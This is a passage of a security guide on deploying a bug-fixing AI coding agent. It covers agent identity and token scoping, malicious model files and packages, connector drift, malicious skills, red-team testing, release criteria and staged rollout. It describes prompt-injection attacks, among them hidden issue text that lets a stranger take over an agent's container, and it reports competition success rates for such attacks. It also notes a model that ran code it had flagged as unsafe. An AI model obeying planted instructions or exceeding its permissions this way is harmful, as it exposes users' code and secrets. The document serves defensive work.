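In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products, published a draft concept paper for a project on agents' identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards rather than inventing new ones. The project is meant to show how an organisation can distinguish agents from people, grant and delegate permissions, link each action to the agent that took it, and track where prompts and data came from.

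OAuth would supply the access tokens. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying running programs, would let an agent prove which program it is. SPIRE implements SPIFFE and checks a program before giving it a cryptographic identity. The paper also lists OpenID Connect for authentication, SCIM for creating and removing identities across systems, and NGAC for detailed access policies.

The paper lists these standards as candidates and doesn't prescribe a design. In the bug-fixing example, they could fit together like this:

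1. SPIRE checks the harness when it starts and gives it a short-lived identity.
2. When a patch is ready, the harness presents that identity to the company's broker and asks for a token for report 4127.
3. The broker checks its policy and obtains a token that specifies the agent, the repository, the permitted actions and an expiry time.
4. The code-hosting service checks the token on each request and logs the agent's name.

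The harness stores no permanent password in this design. The broker still needs a long-lived credential to obtain tokens from the code-hosting service, and that credential is now the most important secret to protect. It is safer in the broker than in the harness because the broker never has to read bug reports or handle patches.

The project covers agents inside organisations, and software development is one of its three suggested uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. The paper also lists open questions, such as how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict.

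Comments on the paper closed on 2 April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In November the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of the comments, a new resource hub and an invitation to submit further comments on a rolling basis. A draft project description was still to come, and the practice guide promised in the paper is further off. Companies can't yet claim to follow the NCCoE's design, but they can use OAuth and SPIFFE now.

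### What a stolen token is worth

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's current token works on all 40 of the company's repositories and lasts a year. The replacement works only on the library's repository and lasts an hour.

The agent doesn't need a token for most of its work. The library is public, so the harness can copy it without logging in. The harness requests a token from the broker only after a patch is ready for a pull request, which happens for about 30 of the 200 daily reports. If each token lasts an hour, an average of 1.25 are valid at any moment (30 ÷ 24).

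Now suppose a debugging log records a token and an outsider finds the log a week later.

| | One-year token, all 40 repositories | One-hour token, library only |
|---|---|---|
| When the outsider finds it | It works for up to 51 more weeks | It expired a week ago |
| What a working copy can read | All the company's private code | Code that is already public |
| What a working copy can change | Every product | The library's unmerged branches and pull requests |
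| Longest possible exposure | 350,400 repository-hours (40 × 8,760) | 1 repository-hour |
| Clean-up after a theft | Cancel the token and check 40 repositories | Check an hour of activity in one repository |

This kind of leak is common. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) confirmed 199 working credentials in public container images, 81 of them for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic. Two of the 199 were GitHub tokens that had no expiry date and exposed private infrastructure. They were in development images for the Apache Doris and Impala projects. An expiry date disables a leaked token even if someone makes a mistake when revoking it, as Cline did when it deleted the wrong token.

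The ratio of 350,400 to 1 exaggerates the benefit, because a program can do a lot of harm in an hour. A one-hour token for all 40 repositories would reduce the exposure to 40 repository-hours, but a quick attacker could still alter every product. A one-year token that could only propose changes to the library would have 8,760 repository-hours of exposure but could do much less damage. If the company can make only one change this week, it should limit what the token can access and do, and shorten its life later.

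Short-lived tokens also do little against an attacker who controls the harness and can keep requesting new ones. The broker should refuse requests for any other repository and cap the number of tokens, perhaps at 60 a day, twice the normal number. An attacker could then only propose bad changes to the library, and an unusual number of requests would alert the company.

Permission to push a branch may include the main branch, so the company has to protect that branch separately in the code-hosting service. Pushing a new branch can also start automatic build jobs, some of which may hold their own publishing secrets. The company should run these jobs on the agent's branches without those secrets until a maintainer has reviewed the change.

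## Check the models, packages and extensions it loads

The package mirror gives the agent only what a maintainer has approved, so the maintainer needs a way to decide what to approve. Model files, tool connectors and skills require the same decision. Packages, model files and connectors can all contain code. A connector also adds text to the prompt, because the harness shows the model a description of each tool. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. Installing a hostile skill therefore exposes the agent to prompt injection.

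### Model files that run code

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, but many weights files can also contain code because they use pickle, the Python format behind several of the inference-server flaws. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that a pickle file is in effect a short program, which can import functions, call them and change existing objects. Pickle files normally use these abilities to rebuild the model, but an attacker can write one that runs malicious code as soon as the model loads.

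The safetensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them, so the loading program has nothing in the file to execute. But the same download may include Python scripts that the model needs, and the weights may contain a backdoor, which no file format can rule out.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model site, and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers of these models, so a team can't avoid the format just by using models from well-known publishers.

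Hugging Face scans these files and displays warnings, but scanners can miss attacks. A scanner may look for the pickled data in a different place than the loading program does, and so never examine the part that runs. It may also fail to identify a function that the file calls indirectly. Scanners also raise many false alarms, because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

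Qin and colleagues' scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. They assembled the test set themselves, and it includes a type of attack they discovered, so the result needs an independent check.

A restricted loader refuses to call any function that isn't on a short list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has such a mode, which *Beyond F1* (2026) describes as a response to pickle's risks. Restricted loaders err on the side of safety and often reject harmless models. One called PickleBall rejected 51 of 252. A team that needs a rejected model can load it once in a disposable microVM, convert it to safetensors and keep only the converted file.

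The bug-fixing agent loads no model files, because the vendor runs the model. If the company starts hosting its own model, it should accept only files in the safetensors format.

### Package names that models invent

Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for a model to suggest it, a practice known as slopsquatting.

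Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist at USENIX Security 2025. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, using about 40,000 programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and some written by a model. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. All 16 models date from 2023 and 2024.

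Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named were invented. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others. The best models have hardly improved, because GPT-4 Turbo's rate was already 3.59% in the older study. Churilov's earlier drafts gave rates about a quarter higher, mostly because Churilov had counted correct code as wrong when a package's import name differed from its registered name.

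*WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports a higher rate, with 47 invented names among the 403 Python modules that five newer models used. This overstates how common invented names are, because the paper counts each name only once, even though real packages appear repeatedly in code.

These studies tested single answers, whereas an agent can look up a name before installing it, but that check works only until somebody registers the name. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one could reach customers of several vendors.

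### A real package with malicious code

Checking a package's name doesn't protect against malicious versions of the genuine package. LiteLLM is a Python library for working with models from many vendors, and people install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, someone published two malicious versions that searched for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials and sent them to an outside server. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that one version ran its malicious code automatically, so a developer only had to install it.

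The attackers probably got in through a vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the project's build system used Trivy, a scanner that attackers had compromised, and that stolen credentials let them upload directly to PyPI. They did not change the public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI gives the total exposure as 2 hours 32 minutes, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down into stages. PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image specifies exact versions.

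PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, say, three days. Three days would have been long enough here. A cooldown works because somebody else examines the release in the meantime, so it offers less protection for obscure packages that nobody is watching. It also delays security fixes, so these need an exception.

### Connectors that change after approval

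*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) surveyed all 21,643 connectors in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner reported a serious weakness in 11.1% of those, an estimate Kraishan lowered to about 7.6% after checking a sample of the findings by hand. Most of the weaknesses were careless settings, such as accepting network connections without a login. The scan found no openly hostile instructions in the connectors' tool descriptions, although it could have missed disguised ones.

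More worryingly, 40.6% of the 8,900 connectors with more than one version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases (4.2%), the connector's remote address had moved to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan says, but users get no notice and can't tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record the tools' definitions, so it can't show when those change.

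An approval should therefore cover particular content and lapse when that content changes. In Docker's flaw with third-party kits, an approval remained valid after the key's destination had changed. For a connector that runs on the company's machine, the harness can compare the files with the approved copy each time it starts. For a remote connector, it can check the host and the tool descriptions, but the code on the other end can change without altering either. The company should run its tracker connector itself, at a fixed version. This also prevents the volunteer who maintains the connector from suddenly changing the agent's behaviour, even by accident.

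### How many skills are malicious?

Published rates of malicious skills differ more than thirtyfold, though the higher rate also counts suspicious ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, ran the suspicious ones in containers and reported 157 (0.16%) as malicious. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, had a model judge 6,309 skills in July and August and classed 5.4% as malicious or suspicious.

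Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Liu and colleagues counted only skills that showed evidence of harmful behaviour in a test run, and they ran only skills that an initial scan had flagged. Pandey and colleagues counted model verdicts, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools. Their sample also left out the least popular skills.

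Even the confirmed cases are disputed. Liu and colleagues took the registries' removal of all 157 skills as support for their labels. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 157 and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear. Duplicates also distort the counts. When Yang and colleagues removed them from another collection of 703 malicious skills, 193 were left. The share of malicious skills in public marketplaces is probably between 0.1% and 5%, a range too wide to be much use to a buyer.

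Marketplaces scan skills, but their scanners often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on one marketplace and found that 81.9% of the flags came from a single scanner, while all three agreed on only 0.69% of skills. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, and the best of those used by marketplaces missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If 100 skills in a marketplace of 10,000 were malicious, this scanner would catch 95 of them and flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only about one warning in twenty would be correct. Users who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore warnings.

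Many of the false alarms occurred because the scanners flagged sensitive actions, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed them for its stated purpose. In some of the misses, the scanner detected the hostile instruction but rated it as minor or dismissed it on review.

A skill's capabilities may matter more than its author's intentions. Half the skills that Pandey and colleagues examined could run shell commands. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but the list only removes approval prompts for those tools and doesn't block any others. Of the skills that relied on outside packages, 99% didn't specify a version for at least one of them, so a package update could make a harmless skill harmful without its author doing anything.

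The bug-fixing agent doesn't need skills from a marketplace. The maintainers can write their own instructions, keep them with the harness's settings and review every change.

### What each check proves

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package a project uses, including packages that other packages depend on. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the one in the lock file.

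A version number without a hash offers limited protection because one release can contain several files, and the version number doesn't specify which one to install. Until July 2026, someone who stole a project's publishing token could have added a malicious file to a years-old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI notice quoted by Willison (2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had used this gap.

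A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a particular file, but not that the file is safe. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the attack, which will help users spot images from someone else. But a malicious image can still carry a valid signature if an attacker steals the key or gets code into the image before LiteLLM signs it.

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code and build service produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open framework, sets three levels for it. Level 1 requires a record of how the supplier built the file. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. Level 3 adds protection against tampering during the build, including tampering by another build through a shared cache, which was the weakness in Cline's release process.

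A provenance check is the check most likely to expose an upload like the one to LiteLLM, because the malicious files didn't come from the project's build system. It would have worked only if LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance records and users had been checking them. PyPI supports these records for projects that publish through an approved build service with short-lived tokens, and LiteLLM has since switched to that method.

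A bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software. A company can use the list to check quickly whether an attack affects it, though the list doesn't stop the attack. Such lists were useful in March because some people had installed LiteLLM without knowing it, as part of an agent framework or connector.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | The installer asked for the approved release | Whether the release still contains the same files |
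| Hash | The file is identical to the approved one | Whether the approved file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this file | Whether a thief has the key, and whether the code is harmful |
| Build provenance | Which source and build service produced the file | Whether the source is harmful |
| Bill of materials | Which components the supplier lists | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |

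These checks make sure that the agent gets the package the maintainer looked at, from the project the maintainer intended, but they cannot show that the package is harmless. EN 304 223 calls for secure supply-chain processes in general terms, so the company has to write the detailed rule itself.

### The rule for a new package

Suppose the agent, working on report 4127, asks for a package that isn't on the mirror. The company's policy already sends such requests to a person, and this rule tells that person what to check:

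```
New package for report 4127
refuse  if only the agent or the report recommends this name
refuse  if a public database lists the package as malicious
refuse  if the version is less than 7 days old
refuse  if earlier releases had build provenance and this one doesn't
ask     one maintainer, if only the tests will use the package
ask     two maintainers, if the library itself will depend on it
record  version, hash of every file, provenance, approvers, date
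repeat  for every other package that it brings in
lapse   if the version, a hash or a dependency changes
```

The first line deals with invented names. The maintainer has to find the package through an independent source, such as the documentation of a project that already uses it. Finding it on PyPI isn't enough, since an attacker may have put it there. If four requests a day are for packages and 5% of the names are invented, the maintainers will see an invented name about every five days. The real share may well be higher, because the packages that models name most often are probably on the mirror already.

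The seven-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Two maintainers can waive it for a security fix, but only if a vulnerability database lists the flaw and the fixed version. A release note isn't enough, because an attacker can also call a malicious release an "urgent security fix".

The rule treats missing provenance as a warning only when the project normally publishes it, because many good packages don't have provenance yet.

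The job that fills the mirror can check the databases, age, provenance and hashes automatically, without installing the package or running any of its code. The maintainer then only has to decide whether this is the right package and whether the fix needs it, which should usually take no more than the three minutes allowed for each request. Often a package already on the mirror will do instead.

A patient attacker can still get past this rule by taking over a real project, publishing through its normal build system and staying unnoticed for more than a week. If only the tests use the package, the malicious code runs in a microVM with no secrets and almost no network access. If the library depends on the package, the code also runs on the computers of everyone who installs the library, where the company's isolation doesn't protect them. The rule therefore requires a second maintainer in that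 case.

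## Test the whole system before release

The company has designed each control separately, and an attacker will look for a gap between them. The cheapest tests should come first, so that expensive testers don't spend time on faults a script could find. EN 304 223 requires testing before deployment but leaves the choice of tests and the pass mark to the company.

| Test, in order | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
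|---|---|---|
| Configuration checks | The running system has the settings that the company wrote down | Whether those settings are the right ones |
| Component scanning | No component has a published flaw that the scanner recognises | Unpublished flaws, unsafe settings and faults in the company's own code |
| Hostile input | How often the agent followed the attacks that the testers tried | How it would respond to other attacks |
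| Boundary checks | Each control refuses the forbidden requests on a list, whatever the model does | Routes that nobody put on the list |
| Independent penetration test | Whether skilled outsiders found a way in during the time they had | That there is no way in |

The company runs all five on a separate copy of the system that has the same settings as the real one but uses fake secrets. If a fake repository token works only on a dummy repository, a leak is harmless and easy to spot.

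### Settings and components

A configuration check compares the running system's settings with a written list. For the bug-fixing agent, the list covers the token's repository and lifetime, the protection on the main branch, the microVM's lack of shared folders and the firewall's default rule. A script can check these in seconds, so the company can run it after every change.

Such a check can still pass a bad policy. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reviews the design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's computer. OpenClaw audits its settings automatically. But users can set permissions globally or for an agent, a session or a tool, and the rules for which setting takes precedence are complex. A user can therefore write a policy that passes the audit but permits something the user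 meant to forbid. The company's policy for each report is six lines long, short enough for a second maintainer to check by reading it.

A component scanner lists the software in an image and looks up each version in vulnerability databases. It would probably find many known vulnerabilities in the agent's eight-month-old container image. It would miss a flaw in the abandoned image converter if nobody has published that flaw, and it wouldn't flag an up-to-date Ray cluster that anyone on the internet can use. The scanner should run without access to any secrets, because the attackers who reached LiteLLM probably got in through a compromised scanner. Eykholt and colleagues recommend scanning images as part of the build, and removing tools and leftover secrets that the agent doesn't need.

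### Try to make the agent follow hostile text

Next, testers plant instructions in every kind of text that the threat model lists, including attachments and package documentation, and record what the agent does. The result depends heavily on how good the attacks are.

The US government demonstrated this in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used the AgentDojo benchmark and counted the agent as hijacked if it carried out a hostile instruction. AgentDojo had no task that involved running an attacker's program, so CAISI added one and gave the agent a command line in a Linux container. CAISI also added tasks for mass data theft and automated phishing. The agent often carried out all three kinds of task.

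Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

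The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure is out of date. The increase from 11% is still relevant to choosing test cases, because a company that tried only the published attacks would have underestimated its risk by a factor of about seven.

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. Across five hostile tasks, single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. Because the tasks were as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious script, CAISI advises looking at the result for each task as well as the average. The malicious script was among the tasks with a high success rate.

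*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The coding scenarios used copies of real repositories, with the hostile text in places such as comments, configuration files and pull request descriptions.

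Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, the rate was 2.51% in coding scenarios, 3.13% when agents operated a screen and mouse, and 4.82% when they used other tools. Despite the low rate per attempt, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady pace against every model, so participants hadn't run out of ideas when the competition ended.

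These rates are hard to turn into a forecast for a real system. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked vendors to turn off their filters. Both made the attacks easier than usual. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks in a single turn, but that is too strong because the rates may undercount successful attacks. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging and submitted only about a quarter of them, and any success they didn't submit counts as a failure. So does an attack that did harm but left a visible sign where the rules required concealment.

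Anthropic proposed the competition and its model came out best, but participants saw only random labels in place of the models' names. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that the models differed sharply and that the differences did not consistently follow capability. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be safer, and has to test the one it plans to use.

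The choice of borrowed attacks also needs care. In later tests, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The organisers have published 95 attacks, all of which beat Qwen and failed against every closed model in the study. If the company ran those 95 against an agent built on one of the closed models, the agent would pass, but that would be almost no evidence that it was secure. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full set on request. Newer attacks should also exist, since Gray Swan held further rounds in 2026, the latest in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

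### Check each boundary without the model

If the model refuses a hostile instruction, the test never reaches the security control behind the model. Testers can get around this by replacing the model with a script that sends forbidden tool calls to the harness, and by running their own hostile program inside the microVM.

| Where the request starts | Forbidden request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
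| In place of the model | Push a branch to the billing repository | The monitor refuses |
| In place of the model | Change the policy | The monitor refuses |
| Inside the microVM | Contact an outside server, another microVM or the cloud metadata service | The firewall blocks it |
| Inside the microVM | Look up a name, or ping an outside machine | The firewall blocks it |
| Inside the microVM | Leave a file for the next run to find | The file is gone |
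| In the finished branch | Include Git settings that contain a command | The harness never runs the command |
| In place of the harness | Ask for a token for another repository, or for a 61st token in one day | The broker refuses |

Testers should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one. If the network is down, every forbidden connection fails and the firewall appears to work, but the permitted connection to the package mirror fails too, so the testers notice the problem. The company should also repeat the checks after a restart.

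Published research won't help much with writing these checks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) screened 743 records from 2023 to 2025 and kept 85 papers on agent security. Only three of these (3.5%) dealt with the security of code execution. Four (4.7%) dealt mainly with what the review calls the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escape. About 66% dealt with attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection. Papers about attacks outnumbered papers about defences by 3.9 to 1.

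These figures probably understate the work on code execution. The review assigns each paper one main type of vulnerability, so a paper in which prompt injection leads to a command may count only as prompt injection. The review is also a preprint, and one reviewer classified most of the papers. It ends in December 2025, so it omits the newer papers in Rashidi's collection. The imbalance is still large, and a test team will find many more hostile prompts to reuse than ready-made checks for a sandbox or a credential broker.

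### What penetration testers found in two products

In a penetration test, skilled people try to break into a system by any route they can find within agreed limits. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM tested two proprietary agent products to find out whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made such products safer than open-source agents.

One product closely resembled the company's bug-fixing agent. When a developer tags a GitHub issue, one set of agents finds the faulty code and proposes a fix. A second set writes patches, a model picks the best one, and a developer reviews it. The testers considered attacks by a stranger who can only open issues and by the owner of a repository that uses the assistant. They had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a copy of the system in an isolated environment, but they designed their attacks on the assumption that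 an attacker could see only the assistant's outputs.

A stranger could take over the assistant's container through a public issue. Several faults contributed:

- When an error report didn't match the code, the assistant often believed the report. An attacker could describe an invented bug and steer the fix.
- GitHub doesn't display some of the text in an issue, but the assistant read all of it. The developer who tagged the issue could see nothing wrong.
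- The assistant explained its failures in public comments. Attackers could refine an attack on their own repositories before using it on someone else's.
- The command tool allowed only listed commands, but some of those could start other programs.
- The container could connect to any outside server and could read cloud storage that held copies of other repositories.
- Monitoring raised no alarm, because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

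A component scan would have found none of this. A boundary check would have found the open network connection, but people had to discover that a comment on a public issue could be used to reach another project's code.

The other product let customers build chat agents from ready-made tools, including a Python interpreter and a tool builder that ran the customer's own code. In one test, the model identified code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Even if the model had refused, users could have run their tools without it from a debugging screen. The container allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage kept data from earlier sessions, so one user might read another's files.

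Afterwards, the testers asked the developers what protection they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's team said that users who tag an issue "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The developers had also trusted the list of commands and the existing cloud security, which had protected ordinary applications with fixed functions. Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent: a sandbox with a restricted network, permissions based on the user and task, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs of the agent's reasoning and actions. They also want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add without security expertise.

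Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and the study doesn't report how long the tests took or whether the repairs worked. The GitHub assistant used open models from 2025 or earlier. A newer model might be harder to fool, but switching to one wouldn't close the network connection or empty the storage.

The company should hire testers who didn't build the system and give them the source code and the threat model, since an attacker with enough time could work out much of this information anyway. The company should also pay the testers to return and test the repairs, because the first repair may not work, as happened with PandasAI and Langflow.

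### Decide what counts as a pass

The company needs to write its release criterion before testing starts. Once the results are in and a launch date is close, people will find reasons why a particular failure doesn't count.

The criterion has to define failure. If a forbidden action takes effect outside the microVM, the company calls it a breach, and a single breach stops the release until somebody fixes the cause and repeats the test. If the model follows hostile text but the controls contain the result, the company records a hijack. Hijack rates are useful for comparing models and for noticing that an update has made hijacks more likely, but they are a poor basis for release because the next attacker may have a better attack.

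Suppose the company runs 200 different attacks against the whole system and sees no breach. If each attack independently has the same chance *p* of causing a breach, the chance of 200 clean results is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. This is less than 5% if *p* is above about 1.5%, so the company can take 1.5% as a 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate per attack. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives nearly the same bound.

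Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds at the 1.5% bound, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or 78%. The agent handles 100 reports in half a day.

| Tests without a breach | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
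| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

At 15 minutes each, 5,840 tests would cost only $292 in microVM time, plus the cost of the model. Finding 5,840 different attacks is harder. If the company's 200 tests were ten ideas with 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, they would be equivalent to ten tests, and the upper bound would be 26%.

The independence assumption fails against real attackers because they adapt. They can read the agent's pull requests, see what had an effect and change the next report, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. They can also reuse an attack that works. In Gray Swan's competition, attacks that made only small changes to a single template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a small team can gain by focusing on one target.

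Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the risk. If every attempt in CAISI's repeated tests had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80%, presumably because some attacks hardly ever worked on some tasks, even when repeated. The 78% figure therefore shows how quickly small risks can add up, but the company shouldn't treat it as a prediction.

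For these reasons, the company's criterion relies on several kinds of evidence:

- Every boundary check gives the correct result, before and after a restart.
- At least 200 hostile reports cause no breach. People who have studied the agent's earlier responses write at least 50 of them.
- The penetration testers find no route from a public report to a secret, another repository or the host, or they confirm that the company has closed every route they found.
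- Maintainers catch all of 20 harmful patches that the testers have hidden among ordinary pull requests.

The last test covers the bad patches that the other controls let through. Twenty patches are a small sample. Reviewers who know about the test will be more alert than usual, so the testers shouldn't announce when it will take place.

### What an assessor can check

A customer may want someone else to confirm the test results. There was no settled way to do this at the start of 2026, when NIST asked the public how to assess the security of a particular agent system and how mature the available methods were.

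ETSI planned TS 104 216 as a companion to EN 304 223, for assessing conformity with that standard. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development. A company should check ETSI's catalogue for a published edition before it agrees a method with an assessor. If there isn't one, the company and the assessor have to decide between them what evidence each requirement needs.

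Provision 5.1.2-6, for example, limits the system's permissions on other systems. The company could hand over its written risk assessment, but an assessor who accepted that alone would not have checked the permissions themselves. The company would do better to add the token's actual settings and the log of a boundary check in which the broker refused a token for the billing repository. For the provisions on testing, an assessor can confirm that the company ran its tests and acted on the results, but whether 200 hostile reports were enough depends on the customer's contract.

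ETSI TS 104 008 describes a different method, for systems that keep changing. According to ETSI, the method turns general requirements into measurable criteria, then collects evidence continuously and produces automated reports. It is aimed at organisations preparing for the EU's AI Act, but it would also suit the bug-fixing agent, because the vendor could change the model a week after an assessor's visit. The boundary checks can run every night and would supply much of the evidence.

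## Deploy in stages, patch, log and respond

A system that passes every test can still behave badly on real bug reports, because people outside the company write things that no tester thought of. The company can limit the damage by giving the agent only a few reports at first and allowing it to take only actions that a maintainer can undo.

### Widen access in steps

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to extend an agent's access as evidence accumulates and to withdraw access after failures. On 24 July 2026, following the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also asked for ways to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. Neither document specifies how much evidence justifies extending access further, so operators set their own conditions.

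| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Old bugs | Fixes 100 closed bugs whose correct fixes are known | The system meets the release criterion, and maintainers would have merged most of the patches |
| Private drafts | Handles 20 new reports a day and shows its patches only to maintainers | Four weeks without a breach or a patch that weakens a safety check |
| Pull requests | Handles 20 reports a day and opens public pull requests | Four more weeks without either, and a fresh set of hostile reports causes no breach |
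| Full load | Handles all 200 reports a day | None |

A breach at any stage stops the agent until somebody fixes the cause. If hijacks become more common, or records are missing from the log, the agent goes back one stage while the company investigates.

Four weeks without an incident is weak evidence that the agent is secure. At 20 reports a day, the agent processes 560 reports in that time. If one in ten thousand is hostile, the expected number of hostile reports is 0.056, so most likely nobody attacked. The four weeks show how the agent handles ordinary work, but the company needs the fresh hostile reports to assess the agent's security.

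Private drafts come before pull requests because publication is hard to reverse. A maintainer can easily close a bad pull request, but by then people may already have read a secret in it.

The company also needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version. It can keep old copies of the harness, policy and microVM image, but the vendor controls the model and may withdraw the old one. ETSI's standard recommends but does not require that developers offer versioned APIs and early access to new models, so the company ought to ask the vendor how long each version will stay available.

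### Changes that reopen the review

ETSI requires developers and system operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. It recommends treating a major system update like a new model, with new security tests, but doesn't define "major". Even a small edit, such as one sentence added to the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model), could make the agent much more willing to follow instructions in a report. The company therefore specifies which checks each kind of change requires.

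| Change | What the company repeats before using it |
|---|---|
| New model version | Hostile reports, harmful-patch test, boundary checks |
| New tool or connector | Threat model, policy review, hostile reports, boundary checks with new forbidden requests |
| Wider permission | Threat model, approval by two maintainers, boundary checks |
| New system prompt | Hostile reports |
| New kind of input, such as attachments | Threat model, hostile reports in the new form |
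| Security patch for the harness, runtime or host | Boundary checks |

The last row is deliberately short because running 200 hostile reports takes 50 hours of microVM time, or a little over six hours with eight running at once. That is acceptable for a new model but too slow for an urgent patch, so the company installs the patch first and runs the hostile reports afterward.

A review also depends on somebody noticing the change. The company should request a specific model version where the vendor offers one, and record which version handled each call. It should keep a history of every edit to the system prompt, as ETSI recommends to developers.

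### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

Sysdig, which sells monitoring software, runs honeypots and measures how long attackers take to try exploiting a flaw after its disclosure. Four of its cases from spring 2026 involve software for AI work.

| Product | Disclosed in 2026 | First attempt | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, an agent framework | 11 May | 3 hours 44 minutes | Checked whether the flaw was there |
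| marimo, a Python notebook | 8 April | 9 hours 41 minutes | Stole credentials in under three minutes |
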